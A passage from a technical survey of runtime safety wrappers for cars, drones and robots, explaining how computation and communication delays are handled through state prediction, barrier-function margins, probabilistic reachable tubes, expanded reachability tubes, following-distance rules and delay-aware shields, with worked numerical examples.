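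If the three commands in transit are already for −4 m/s², the car will have slowed to 19.4 m/s when the next command takes effect, and the correct limit is about −4.5 m/s². A wrapper that corrected for the delay but didn't account for its recent commands would command −5.2 m/s² and brake harder than necessary. A wrapper with no correction would command −4 m/s², which is too little braking.

*Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (Molnar, Kiss and colleagues, 2021) proves the corresponding result in continuous time. A command affects the real state only after the latency τ, but the predicted state responds at once and follows the same equations as a system with no delay. The existing theory of barrier functions therefore applies to the predicted state without change. The real state follows the same path τ later, so if the predicted state never leaves the safe set,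 neither does the real state.

Prediction does not remove the delay. For the first τ seconds, the system runs on commands that the wrapper did not choose, so both papers assume that it is safe during that period. After that, the wrapper still cannot respond to an unexpected event for τ seconds, because it cannot withdraw commands already in the buffer.

### When the prediction is wrong

Singletary and colleagues protect against errors by requiring the barrier condition to hold for every state in a small set around the prediction. This is much simpler if the set does not grow during the forward simulation. They therefore add a feedback loop that stops nearby paths from moving apart.

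They tested the method in a simulation of a Segway, an unstable two-wheeled vehicle that had to stay within 0.5 m of its starting point. An ordinary barrier condition kept it there at 40 decisions per second but failed at 20, and also failed when the team added a 30 ms delay. The robust condition kept the Segway within its limits, but the paper does not separate the effect of the prediction from that of the extra margin.

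Molnar and colleagues write the allowance for errors as a term in the barrier condition. If the prediction can be off by at most ε, they subtract the largest amount by which an error of that size could change the condition:

rate of change of h − (L₁ + L₂)ε − L₃ε|u| ≥ −αh

Every h here is evaluated at the predicted state, and u is the command. The Lipschitz constants L₁, L₂ and L₃ are upper limits on how fast each part of the condition can change as the state changes. The third part grows with the size of the command because an error in the state also causes an error in the command's predicted effect. These limits are worst-case, so the system may stay further from the boundary of the safe region than it needs to.

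In the paper's driving example, an automated car follows a human driver, and its speed in metres per second must stay below twice the gap in metres. The delay is 1 s, at the upper end of the range given in the paper for the engine and transmission of passenger cars. A wrapper that ignored the delay broke the speed rule even while the driver ahead kept a constant speed. A predictor that assumed the driver would hold a constant speed worked until the driver braked at 2 m/s², and then it failed too.

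The version that held assumed that the driver might change speed by up to 2.5 m/s². After a delay τ, the prediction can be wrong by up to 2.5τ in speed and 1.25τ² in position. For a delay of 1 s, these errors are 2.5 m/s and 1.25 m, and allowing for them in this controller has the same effect as adding 2.1 m of distance. For a delay of 0.5 s, the equivalent is 0.73 m, so halving the delay reduces the extra distance by about two thirds.

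A wrapper can also be wrong about the delay itself. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (Kiss, Daş and colleagues, March 2026) examines this case along with a related problem, which is that a late response usually has to be stronger and may exceed what the brakes can do. In the paper's method, the controller sets how fast the command changes, and the command becomes part of the state. One barrier function can then limit the command while another protects the distance. The two may conflict, for example when keeping the distance would require braking harder than the limit allows, and the paper derives a condition under which a solution always exists.

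In the simulation, a car approached another at 20 m/s. The car ahead drove at a steady 14 m/s, braking was limited to 1.96 m/s², and commands took effect after 1.2 s. A wrapper that ignored the delay violated both the distance rule and the braking limit. With a correct prediction, the car behaved exactly as it would have without the delay, except that each command was sent 1.2 s earlier.

The team then gave the predictor a delay of 0.6 s, half the true value. At a closing speed of 6 m/s, the missing 0.6 s amounts to 3.6 m, and the car violated the distance rule. Adding a robustness term prevented the violation. The term is largest at the edge of the safe set and shrinks exponentially as h grows, so it hardly affects a car that is far from danger. If the prediction error disturbs the controller by no more than the term allows for, the system stays in its safe set. For larger errors, the proof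 guarantees only that the system stays in a somewhat larger set that grows with the error. The simulation tested one wrong delay behind a car moving at constant speed, so it does not cover the mistake about the other driver that made the simple predictor of Molnar and colleagues fail.

### Reachable sets for random systems

All of these methods need a bound on the error. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the hovering drone's reachable set contains every state, and no action would pass a check that started from it. *Safety Assurance of Stochastic Systems* (Chen, 2025), a set of lecture slides, describes a method that uses a hypothetical copy of the drone without noise. The copy starts in the same state and receives the same commands, and ordinary tools can compute its reachable set. The wrapper then enlarges that set in every direction by a radius r, which it chooses so that the real drone is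 within r of its copy with probability at least 1 − δ.

For a latency τ, the radius is

r = σ √[ (e^(2cτ) − 1)/(2c) · (ε₁n + ε₂ ln(1/δ)) ]

Here σ is the strength of the noise and n is the number of state variables. The distance between two noise-free paths grows at most in proportion to e^(cτ), where c is a constant. The factors ε₁ = ln(1/(1 − ε²))/ε² and ε₂ = 2/ε² depend on a number ε between 0 and 1, which the user may choose to minimize the radius r. When c is zero, the fraction becomes τ, and the radius follows the square-root law from the previous section.

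The table gives the radius for one state variable, noise of 0.2 m/√s and a δ of 1 per cent.

| Latency | c = −2 per second | c = 0 | c = 2 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 21 cm | 23 cm | 25 cm |
| 0.2 s | 27 cm | 32 cm | 40 cm |
| 0.4 s | 32 cm | 45 cm | 71 cm |
| 1.0 s | 35 cm | 71 cm | 261 cm |

The value of c hardly matters at a latency of 0.1 s, but at one second it determines whether prediction is useful at all. An unstable machine amplifies every early gust, so its radius grows exponentially. A drone whose controller pulls it back towards its planned path has a negative c, and its radius never exceeds 36 cm, however long the check takes. The controller has to keep running while the wrapper computes, as the feedback in the old plan of Schürmann and colleagues does.

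An older way to find the radius uses only the average squared distance between the drone and its copy. That makes r proportional to √(1/δ), whereas in Chen's formula it depends on √ln(1/δ). For a latency of 0.1 s, c = 0 and a δ of 1 per cent, the older radius is 63 cm and Chen's is 23 cm. If δ is one in a million, the older radius is 63 m and Chen's is 36 cm. At that δ, the exact margin for a drone beside a single wall, from the reflection principle, is 31 cm. Chen's radius is smaller because its derivation averages an exponential function of the deviation instead of its square. Large deviations make the exponential enormous, so if its average is modest, they must be very rare.

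These radii apply at a single moment, so they miss paths that touch the wall and return. *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (Liu, Jafarpour and Chen, 2025) therefore bounds the deviation over the whole interval, giving a tube around the noise-free path that contains the entire random path with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof turns the exponential average into a nonnegative quantity whose expected value never increases. The probability that such a quantity ever reaches K times its starting value is at most 1/K.

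When c is zero or positive, the tube's width at its end matches the table's value for a single moment, but the tube is wider than necessary at the beginning. With c = 0 and a latency of 0.4 s, its radius is 45 cm from the start. For negative c, Chen's slides give a second formula, which divides the interval into short pieces and gives a narrower tube only over longer times. For c = −2 per second and a latency of one second, it gives a radius of about 56 cm, compared with 71 cm from the formula for c = 0, which is also valid for negative c. At 0.4 s, the formula for c = 0 gives a slightly smaller radius.

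The tube lets the wrapper check a noise-free path instead of random ones. The wrapper shrinks the safe set by the tube's radius and checks whether the noise-free path stays inside the smaller set. Liu and colleagues call this set erosion. If the path stays inside, the real system stays in the original safe set for the whole interval with probability at least 1 − δ. To leave room for the fallback, the wrapper should shrink the recoverable set instead of the safe set.

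When the drone drifts towards the wall at 0.5 m/s with a latency of 0.4 s, the copy covers 20 cm and the tube adds 45 cm, so the drone has to be 65 cm from the edge when the sensor takes its measurement. The exact first-passage formula gives about 51 cm for the same risk of 1 per cent. The tube method needs 14 cm more, but it also works for nonlinear systems with many state variables, for which nobody has an exact formula. The extra distance grows with the number of variables. For a drone model with ten of them, the radius at 0.1 s and c = 0 grows from 23 to 35 cm, because the tube allows for deviations in all ten directions even if only one of them leads to the wall.

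## Intervening earlier to allow for the delay

Predicting the state at every decision takes computing time. A wrapper can avoid most of this work by using a safety margin, which means intervening when the state comes within a set distance of the unsafe region. Engineers calculate this distance in advance from how far the state can move before a verdict takes effect. At run time, the wrapper only has to check whether the state is inside the margin. If the margin is too small, the fallback may start too late for any action to keep the state out of the unsafe region, and if it is too large, the wrapper repeatedly interrupts an agent that was in no danger.

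### Expanding the tube by one control period

*Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) derives the margin from the control period. It starts from the backward reachable tube introduced in the first section. A solver gives each state a value V, the closest the system will come to the failure region under the best control and the worst allowed disturbance. The tube contains all states where V is zero or negative. Borquez studies wrappers that leave the nominal controller alone while V is positive and apply the best control once V reaches zero.

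This rule is safe if the wrapper monitors the state continuously. A digital wrapper checks the state only once per control period, so it can miss the moment V reaches zero. At 20 m/s, the car from the first section enters the tube 25 m from the wall. If it is 25.5 m away at one tick of a 50 ms clock, it is 24.5 m away at the next, and full braking comes too late.

Engineers often allow for the delay by switching at a small positive value of V, which they tune by hand. Borquez instead computes a one-step expanded tube, which contains every state from which worst-case control and disturbance could drive the system into the original tube within one control period. The control is assumed to be worst-case because the untrusted nominal controller chooses it during that period. An ordinary reachability solver can compute the expanded tube by treating the original tube as the failure region and using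 one period as the time horizon.

Suppose the car's nominal controller can accelerate the car at up to 3 m/s². In the worst case, the car covers 1.0 m and reaches 20.15 m/s during the 50 ms delay, then needs 25.4 m to stop. The edge of the expanded tube is therefore 26.4 m from the wall.

Borquez tested both tubes on a simulated Dubins car, a model of a vehicle that moves at a fixed speed and can only steer. The car drove at 0.3 m/s, turned at up to 0.75 radians per second and had to cross an enclosure with four round obstacles, while a random disturbance of up to 0.03 m/s pushed it off course. The nominal controller ignored the obstacles, so only the wrapper could prevent a collision. Borquez ran each setting 100 times.

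| Control period | Safe runs, original tube | Safe runs, expanded tube | Median penetration, original tube | Median penetration, expanded tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 11 | 67 | 15.7 mm | 7.5 mm |
| 0.2 s | 5 | 82 | 27.8 mm | 5.7 mm |
| 0.3 s | 6 | 85 | 35.7 mm | 16.3 mm |
| 0.4 s | 6 | 86 | 46.1 mm | 12.1 mm |

(Penetration is how far the car went into an obstacle at the worst point of a failed run. The paper's text puts the best result at 89 safe runs, but its table has no number above 86.)

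### Why some runs still failed

The expanded tube prevented most collisions, but between 14 and 33 runs in each setting still failed. This is surprising because, according to Borquez's Proposition 1, a system that starts outside the expanded tube stays safe. The proof covers where the system can be at the next tick. By construction, it cannot yet be inside the original tube. If it is still outside the expanded tube, the nominal controller may continue. If it is between the two tubes' boundaries, the wrapper switches to the best control, which keeps it out of the original tube from then on.

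The method is weakest after the switch, because the best control keeps the car out of the tube only if it can change at every instant, and the wrapper holds each command for a whole period. In 0.4 s the car can turn by 17 degrees, so a turn that was right at the start of the period may be wrong halfway through. Borquez acknowledges after the tests that the method "does not provide guarantees", and suggests computing the safety sets directly in discrete time. The braking car avoids this problem. Its best control is full braking until it stops, so holding the command does no harm.

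It is also odd that the expanded tube did better with longer periods. Borquez's likely explanation is that the expansion assumes the nominal controller heads for the obstacle by the quickest route, which the real one did not do. The unused part of the margin grows with the period and can absorb errors from held commands. The grid on which Borquez computed the tubes may also have contributed. Its points were 2 cm apart, and the car can move at most 3.3 cm in 0.1 s, so the expansion was less than two grid cells wide. The median penetration with the expanded tube was below 2 cm at every period. A test on a finer grid would show how much of the failure rate comes from rounding.

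These results don't show that slower control is safer, because with the original tube, the median penetration tripled as the period rose from 0.1 to 0.4 s. A larger expansion probably also made the wrapper intervene more often, but the study did not measure that.

### Adding the computing delay to the period

Borquez's wrapper reads the state and switches in the same instant. With an intervention latency τ and a control period Δt, the expansion has to cover a longer horizon, Δt + τ. Suppose an observation at time 0 shows the system just outside the trigger, so the wrapper lets the nominal controller continue. The next observation comes at Δt, and a switch based on it takes effect at Δt + τ, so nothing stops the nominal controller until then.

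The car in the first section has a latency of 140 ms and a control period of 50 ms, for a total of 190 ms. In that time, it can travel 3.9 m and reach 20.6 m/s, and it then needs 26.4 m to stop. The trigger should therefore be 30.3 m from the wall. If the engineers allowed only for the control period, they would set the trigger at 26.4 m, and the car could still hit the wall at almost 8 m/s.

This calculation assumes the worst case for the first 140 ms, although the commands for that time have already been sent. A wrapper that records those commands can predict the car's motion over the 140 ms and expand the tube only for the remaining delay. Both durations must be upper bounds, because a single late verdict can put the car inside the tube.

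### Looking two decision periods ahead

The fallback may run on its own clock, which adds another delay. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a programming framework for robots, allows for this. Its monitor runs once every period Δ and switches to the fallback unless the system is certain to stay in the safe set for the next 2Δ, whatever commands the nominal controller sends.

A monitor that looks only one period, Δ, ahead can switch too late. At time 0 it finds that nothing can go wrong before Δ and lets the nominal controller continue. At Δ the system may be at the edge of the safe set. The monitor then switches, but the fallback is a separate program that may not send its next command until almost 2Δ, and by then the system may have left the safe set. Looking 2Δ ahead at time 0 ensures that the system is still safe when the fallback's first command arrives. The proof also requires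 that the fallback can keep the system in the safe set from any state within it, so the "safe set" has to be a recoverable set.

The nominal controller regains control only in a smaller set of states, from which no sequence of commands can take the system out of the safe set within 2Δ. This gives the monitor time to run again before the system can leave the safe set.

In the drone software, the monitor ran every 150 ms and the fallback every 60 ms. The rule therefore uses a 300 ms lookahead, although 150 + 60 = 210 ms would be enough if every program ran on time. This rule is simpler, works for any fallback with a period of up to Δ, and leaves some slack for delays.

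This slack did not cover every delay. In 104 hours of simulated flight, the fallback prevented 109 potential failures, but the drone crashed 34 times. In every crash, the monitor had switched to the fallback, but the operating system did not run it in time. If the two counts do not overlap, almost a quarter of the dangerous situations ended in a crash. The crashes do not contradict the theorem, which assumes that programs run on schedule. At its average speed of about 4 m/s, the drone travelled about 40 cm during every extra 100 ms of delay. Desai and colleagues expect that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when programs run, would have prevented these crashes.

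### How far the sensors must reach

A margin does not help with an obstacle that the sensors detect too late. Kousik, Vaskov and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the gap between safety and real-time performance in receding-horizon trajectory design*, calculate the minimum sensing distance for a robot that follows one short plan while it computes the next:

D ≥ (T + τ_plan) · v_max + 2ε

Here τ_plan is the time reserved for planning, T is the duration of each plan, v_max is the top speed, and ε is the largest error in the robot's estimate of its position. The method, called *reachability-based trajectory design*, uses precomputed reachable sets to select a plan that avoids every obstacle the sensors have found. If the robot finds no safe plan within τ_plan, it brakes inside the region already found safe for the old plan.

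*Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (2019) derives each term in a short proof. While the robot computes a new plan, it follows the old one and moves up to τ_plan · v_max. It then follows the new plan for up to T, moving up to T · v_max. Position error can add ε in each phase. Any obstacle within the sum of these distances could affect the new plan, so the sensors must detect it before planning starts.

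Every plan has to last long enough to cover the robot's stopping distance. For Kousik and colleagues' Segway, a plan duration T of 1 s is enough, although the planning time of 0.5 s and the stopping time of about 1.5 s add up to 2 s. The Segway stops within 0.625 m, the distance it covers in 0.5 s at its top speed of 1.25 m/s, so a 1 s plan at constant speed clears enough space for braking. Apart from the error term, reducing T from 2 s to 1 s cuts the minimum sensing distance from 3.1 to 1.9 m without weakening the guarantee.

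For a full-size car, *Guaranteed Safe Reachability-based Trajectory Design for a High-Fidelity Model* (2019) uses the same reasoning and sets T to at least τ_plan + D_stop/v_max, where D_stop is the stopping distance. If T is as short as this allows, the sensing distance becomes

D = D_stop + 2 · τ_plan · v_max + 2ε

D therefore includes the distance the car travels during two rounds of planning. If the sensors detect an obstacle just after planning has started, the planner can't account for it until the next round, and the plan from that round must leave room for another round of planning before the car brakes. At 11 m/s the car needs 15.4 m to stop. With a planning time of 0.5 s and position errors of up to 10 cm in each direction, D is 26.7 m. If planning took 1 s, D would be 37.7 m.

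The paper adds sensor processing time to τ_plan and any brake delay to T. At 11 m/s, 100 ms of extra sensor processing therefore requires 2.2 m more sensing distance, and 100 ms of extra brake delay requires 1.1 m more. An engineer who could remove only one of these delays should remove the one in sensor processing.

Sensors have a limited range, so slow planning also limits how fast the car may drive. With a range of 40 m, a braking deceleration of 8 m/s² and no position error, the highest safe speed is 25.3 m/s if planning takes no time. It falls to 23.7 m/s if planning takes 0.1 s, 18.5 m/s if it takes 0.5 s and 13.9 m/s if it takes 1 s.

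Moving obstacles increase the distance further, because they can approach while the robot plans and drives. *REFINE* (2022) replaces v_max with the sum of the vehicle's and the obstacle's top speeds, and adds half the diagonal of the vehicle's outline. For two cars approaching each other at 11 m/s each, with the same T and τ_plan as before, this gives about 55 m. The wrapper can also treat areas that the sensors cannot see as obstacles moving at the highest allowed speed, since a car may come out of them at any moment.

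### A safe following distance

In traffic, the hazard is often a car that travels ahead in the same direction. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that engineers at the company Mobileye proposed in 2017, requires a following distance that is safe in a specific worst case. The car ahead brakes as hard as it can, at b_max. The following car keeps accelerating at a for its whole response time ρ and then brakes at only b_min, the weakest braking that the rule allows it to use. If the following car starts at speed v and the car ahead at v_f, the required distance is

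d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

The first two terms are the distance the following car covers during its response time, and the third is its braking distance from the higher speed. The last term is the distance the car ahead covers before it stops. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

In the following table, both cars travel at 20 m/s, a is 2 m/s², b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². With these values, the car ahead stops in 25 m.

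| Response time | Travel before braking | Braking distance | Following distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 2 m | 51 m | 28 m |
| 0.5 s | 10 m | 55 m | 40 m |
| 1 s | 21 m | 61 m | 57 m |

Even with no response time, the car would have to stay 25 m behind, because it may brake only half as hard as the car ahead. A response time of 0.1 s adds only 3 m to this distance, but one of 1 s more than doubles it. Most of that increase is the distance the car covers in that second at 20 m/s. About a third comes from its acceleration during the delay, mainly because it then has to brake from 22 m/s instead of 20.

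For a wrapped car, ρ should include the control period as well as the intervention latency, for the same reason as in the expanded tube. The distances in the table also depend on the assumed braking limits. If the car ahead can brake at 10 m/s², its stopping distance is 5 m shorter, so every distance in the table must increase by 5 m.

### Fixed margins and margins that depend on the state

The simplest margin is a constant, which *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (Tan, Daş and colleagues, 2024) adds to the barrier condition. In its simplest form, the condition requires h at the next sample to be at least (1 − γ)h + δ, where γ is between 0 and 1. The margin δ must be at least the largest slope of h times the highest speed of the state times the control period, so h can fall by no more than δ between two samples. If h is at least δ at the end of a period, it cannot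 have been negative at any time during that period. The condition therefore also rules out brief drops below zero that a check at each sample would miss.

If a drone can fly at up to 2 m/s and h is its distance from a wall, the margin δ is 20 cm for a control period of 0.1 s. Tan and colleagues note that δ is usually small because control periods are short. But with a period of one second, δ is 2 m, and the drone has to keep this margin even when it is hardly moving.

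For the stopping car, with the 190 ms horizon from above, the necessary margin depends on the car's speed. A fixed margin has to cover the highest speed, here 40 m/s, so it is larger than necessary at low speeds.

| Speed | Stopping distance | Trigger with a speed-dependent margin | Trigger with a fixed margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6.3 m | 8.9 m | 16.8 m |
| 20 m/s | 25.0 m | 30.3 m | 35.5 m |
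| 40 m/s | 100.0 m | 110.5 m | 110.5 m |

At 10 m/s, the fixed margin makes the wrapper intervene almost twice as far from the wall as necessary. If engineers had instead tuned the margin in tests at 20 m/s, it would be 5.3 m, which is about 5 m too short at 40 m/s.

A margin that depends on the state can still be based on the worst possible commands. At 20 m/s, 3.8 m of the 5.3 m covers the distance the car travels at its present speed, and the other 1.5 m is needed only because the nominal controller might accelerate. If the controller were known to be about to coast, the wrapper could drop the 1.5 m. Desai and colleagues chose not to use such knowledge in their monitor, because they wanted a proof that depends only on the nominal controller's range of possible commands.

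Their drone's battery check combines both kinds of margin. The wrapper lands the drone if the remaining charge, minus the most the drone could use in 2Δ, is less than the charge needed to land from the greatest height the drone reaches. Using this fixed height makes the landing charge easy to compute in advance, but it makes a low-flying drone land earlier than necessary. Charge changes more slowly than position, so the battery monitor can run less often than the collision monitor.

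Another way to allow for the control period is to correct the command itself. Bahati, Ong and Ames (2023), in *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, compare this with simply accepting small violations. If the controller samples often enough, the system stays within a slightly enlarged safe set, which may be acceptable when the original limit already includes a reserve. To respect the original limit, they add a push in the direction that increases h, with a strength proportional to 1/ε. They prove that this keeps the system in the original safe set if the control period T satisfies

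T < μ/(B(εL + M))

Here μ is a lower limit on how strongly the control affects h near the edge, and B is the highest speed of the state. L is an upper limit on how fast the nominal command changes with the state, and M is the corresponding limit for the control's effect on h.

The allowed period is longest when the push has an intermediate strength. Strengthening the push (reducing ε) lengthens the period at first, but B includes the effect of the push, so a very strong push moves the state faster and shortens the period again. The theorem gives no guarantee for periods longer than the maximum. Bahati and colleagues call this limit conservative and add that some of its constants are difficult to find in practice.

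Their less cautious alternative recomputes the command only when the barrier condition is about to fail. The time between updates then depends on the actual state, so the controller can hold a harmless command for longer. However, the system has to monitor the condition continuously, and the new command has to take effect immediately. If either takes time, this method also needs a margin for latency.

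### What the margin costs

*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) describes a conflict between safety and the use of the nominal controller. One common method predicts where the nominal controller will take the system over a fixed time and switches to the fallback if the system would break a safety rule. Because of inertia and delays, this can be too late. A car that coasts at 20 m/s and looks one second ahead first predicts a collision 20 m from the wall, when it has already been in the tube for 5 m. Switching at the edge of the recoverable set is safe but rules out some harmless actions. For example, if the fallback can only brake, the wrapper may stop a car that was about to steer round the obstacle.

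Miller and colleagues therefore train the switching rule by reinforcement learning. They reward use of the nominal controller and modify the reward so that unsafe behaviour brings no advantage. In most of their aircraft scenarios, the trained rule used the nominal controller significantly more than existing methods did. A better switching rule can recover some of the nominal controller use lost to a cautious margin, but it cannot shorten the safety check's delay.

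Desai and colleagues measured the slowdown on a drone course with obstacles close to the route. The drone took 10 s on average with the nominal controller alone, but could crash. It took 24 s with the fallback alone and 14 s with the wrapper. During the 104 hours of simulated flight, however, the nominal controller was in control for more than 96 per cent of the time. The average intervention rate is a poor guide to the slowdown on a task that keeps the machine close to hazards.

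For the hovering drone, the loss rises steeply with latency. Suppose the drone's distance from the wall during its task is normally distributed, with a mean of 50 cm and a standard deviation of 15 cm. For a risk of 1 per cent, the previous section's formula with c = 0 gave margins of 23, 32 and 45 cm at latencies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 s. The drone would be inside the margin in 4, 12 and 37 per cent of checks respectively. Quadrupling the latency only doubles the margin but makes interventions about ten times as frequent, because the wider margin extends into the area where the drone works.

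On a road, the same loss means lower capacity. If every car is 5 m long and follows at the distance given in the table above, a lane of traffic moving at 20 m/s can carry about 2,200 cars per hour with a response time of 0.1 s, 1,600 with 0.5 s, and 1,200 with 1 s.

### When no permitted state is left

If the margin keeps growing, it eventually covers the whole safe set. For example, suppose a drone flies in a corridor where its centre can be at most 50 cm from the nearer wall. Under the condition of Tan and colleagues, the drone can stay still only where h is at least δ/γ. With a top speed of 2 m/s and γ = 1, this is possible only if the control period is no longer than 0.25 s, the time the drone takes to fly from the middle to a wall at top speed. At exactly 0.25 s, the drone can stay still only in the middle of the corridor. With γ = 0.5, which makes the drone approach the walls more gradually,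 the limit is 0.125 s. If the period exceeds the limit, no command can satisfy the condition, even in the middle.

Gusts lead to a similar limit. The margin for a 1 per cent risk grows with the square root of the latency and reaches 50 cm at just under half a second. At longer latencies, the wrapper intervenes wherever the drone is. If the fallback is to hover in the same corridor, intervening does not help, because the drone would still be exposed to the same gusts.

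A long delay can leave even a stationary machine without a permitted state, because the expanded tube assumes that the nominal controller may accelerate until the next verdict takes effect. A car at rest that can accelerate at 3 m/s² and brake at 8 m/s² needs 7 cm of free space with a horizon of 190 ms, 8.3 m with a horizon of 2 s, and 52 m with a horizon of 5 s. In a car park with 20 m of free space in front of the car, the wrapper with the 5 s horizon would never let the car start.

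One remedy is to restrict what the nominal controller can do while a safety check is running. If the wrapper limits the car's acceleration to 0.5 m/s², the free space needed for a horizon of 5 s falls from 52 to 6.6 m. Another remedy is to keep the brakes on during the check and let each approved command expire after one second, at which point the car brakes automatically. The car then needs only 2.1 m of free space, but it spends most of its time standing still.

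## Shields for delays that vary at random

A margin for the longest possible delay makes a wrapper strict at every decision, even if most verdicts arrive early. A wrapper that tracks the age of its latest observation can be strict only when that observation is out of date. This requires a model of both the environment's random movements and the random delays.

### Why delay requires a larger state

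Designers of shields usually model the environment as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each possible next state, which depends only on the current state and action. A shield can therefore be a table, computed in advance, of the actions it permits in each state.

Suppose a drone's distance from a wall is a whole number of cells, and the drone crashes at zero. In each step it can advance one cell, hold its position or retreat two cells. Each step also has a 10 per cent chance of a gust, which pushes the drone one cell towards the wall. Retreating is always safe, because the drone ends up at least one cell farther from the wall even in a gust.

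When observations arrive late, the drone may have moved since it was last observed, so the model needs a larger state that combines the last observed state, the actions taken since then and the current delay. *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* (2025) credits this technique to Altman and Nain (1992) and to Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003).

The table gives the highest probability with which the drone can still avoid a crash after each action.

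| Last seen at | Action since | Delay | Advance | Hold | Retreat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cells | none | 0 steps | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 cells | hold | 1 step | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 cells | advance | 1 step | 81% | 99% | 100% |

All three rows have the same last observation, but advancing is risk-free in one and fails almost one time in five in another.

### How the delay changes from step to step

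Narasimhan, Bhat and Chinchali (2023), in *Safe Networked Robotics with Probabilistic Verification*, build such a model for robots that a remote server controls over a wireless network. The robot puts a time stamp on each observation, and the server returns a command with the same stamp. The delay τ is the number of steps since the stamp on the latest command. From one step to the next, it can change in three ways:

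- If no command arrives, the delay grows by one step. The last observed state stays the same, and the model adds the latest action to its list.
- If a command based on the present state arrives, the delay falls to zero and the list becomes empty.
- If a command arrives that is based on a newer observation, but not on the present state, the delay stays the same or falls to a value above zero. The model removes the actions that the robot took before that observation.

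A table gives the probability of each new delay, given the current one. When a newer observation arrives, the model multiplies it by the probability that the environment moved from the old observed state to the new one under the listed actions.

Suppose the drone's observations are delayed by either zero or one step, and that after a fresh observation the next one has a 20 per cent chance of being late. The drone is three cells from the wall and advances. There is a 72 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.9) that the next observation is fresh and shows the drone two cells from the wall, and an 8 per cent chance that it is fresh and shows the drone one cell away. In the remaining 20 per cent of cases, the observation is late and the model moves to the last row of the table.

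### From a threshold to a safety target

Narasimhan and colleagues' ε-shield permits an action if the highest achievable probability of staying safe afterward is at least ε. If no action reaches ε, the shield permits only the safest one. With ε = 0.9, the drone's shield blocks just one entry in the table, the second advance in the last row.

The threshold ε applies to one action, while the designer usually has a target δ for the probability of staying safe throughout the task. That probability can fall below ε if the controller takes several permitted risks in a row, or exceed ε if risky situations are rare. Narasimhan and colleagues therefore start with ε = 0 and raise it in small steps. At each step they compute the probability that the nominal controller and the shield together stay safe throughout the task, and they stop when it reaches δ.

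Suppose the drone starts three cells from the wall with a fresh observation. Its nominal controller ignores delay: it advances if the last observation shows the wall at least three cells away, and retreats otherwise. The first advance is safe, and the controller then retreats if the next observation is fresh. With probability 0.2 that observation is late, so the controller uses the old reading of three cells and advances again. This second advance ends in a crash 19 per cent of the time, so the drone crashes in 0.2 × 0.19, or 3.8 per cent, of flights.

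For a safety target of 99 per cent, a search that raises ε in steps of 0.1 changes nothing up to ε = 0.8, and the drone remains 96.2 per cent safe. At 0.9, the shield blocks the second advance. If it makes the drone hold instead, safety rises to 99.8 per cent and the search stops. For a target of 95 per cent, the search stops at ε = 0 and the shield never intervenes, although the controller sometimes takes an action with a 19 per cent risk.

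The search succeeds whenever the target is achievable. Raising ε can only remove actions, so the worst behaviour the shield permits never becomes less safe, and at ε = 1 only the safest actions remain.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that shields that judge each action separately guarantee no particular level of safety, so a shield must check the whole task. The paper also proves that no shield can keep every agent within a given risk limit without interfering with some agents that already meet it. The proof resembles this example. A robot enters one of two rooms with equal probability, each room offers a harmless action and a fatal one, and the limit is a 50 per cent risk. A robot that would take the fatal action in only one room meets the limit, while a robot that would take it in both always fails. The shield sees only the room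 the robot has entered. If it permits the fatal action in both rooms, it lets the second robot fail. If it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with a robot that would take the fatal action only in that room and so already meets the limit.

Narasimhan and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting the shield to one known controller, but engineers then have to repeat the search whenever they replace the controller. If the controller is unknown, for example because a person steers the robot, the search can assume the least safe behaviour that the shield permits. For the drone, this would rule out every risky action, because a controller that repeatedly takes a 1 per cent risk eventually crashes.

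### Results in simulation and on a small car

Narasimhan and colleagues simulated a robot crossing an 8 × 8 grid with a moving obstacle, and a car that had to stay at least 5 m behind another. The maximum delay ranged from zero to three steps. In both simulations, the set of starting states with a best achievable safety above 95 per cent shrank as the delay grew. For the same δ, a longer delay also reduced performance. The robot more often failed to reach its goal within 50 steps, and the car followed at a greater distance. Raising δ had a similar effect.

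They also tested the shield on two one-tenth-scale cars. The following car sent laser scans over Wi-Fi to a server, which returned driving commands, and it had to stay at least 0.2 m behind the leader. It did so only with the shield. The average distance was under 1.25 m during the first ten seconds, when the delay was below 100 ms, and around 1.5 m later, when the delay was about 200 ms. These figures come from different parts of a run, so changes in the leader's driving may have contributed to the difference. The team set ε to 0.95 directly, so the test shows that the shield works on a physical car but not whether the search achieves a given δ.

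If designers know only the maximum delay, the shield has to treat every observation as that old, even when a fresher one is available. Knowing the delay probabilities enlarged the set of safe starting states at a maximum delay of three steps. The simulated robot reached its goal more often, and both the simulated car and the small car followed more closely. However, the simulated delay was zero most of the time, which favours a shield that can use fresh observations. The benefit would be smaller on a network where delays are usually near the maximum.

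### From a slow network to a slow check

The delay in these tests is mainly communication delay, the time for an observation to reach the server and a command to return. The shield runs on the robot and only looks up an entry in a table, so it adds very little delay.

The larger state is still useful when the safety check is slow. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) notes that only the sum of the observation, computing and execution delays matters for decisions. An observation that is 200 ms old creates the same uncertainty whether a network or a safety check caused the delay.

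The shield on the robot acts at the last moment and can read the observation's age from the time stamp, whereas a slow wrapper has to start its check before anyone knows how long it will take. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (Wikman, Proutiere and Broman, 2025) solves a similar problem for controllers. Its agent prepares an action for each arrival time it allows for, and a buffer next to the machine selects the one that matches the actual delay. The buffer discards any set of actions that arrives later. A slow wrapper could return its verdict in the same form, for example "advance if this arrives within one step, otherwise retreat".

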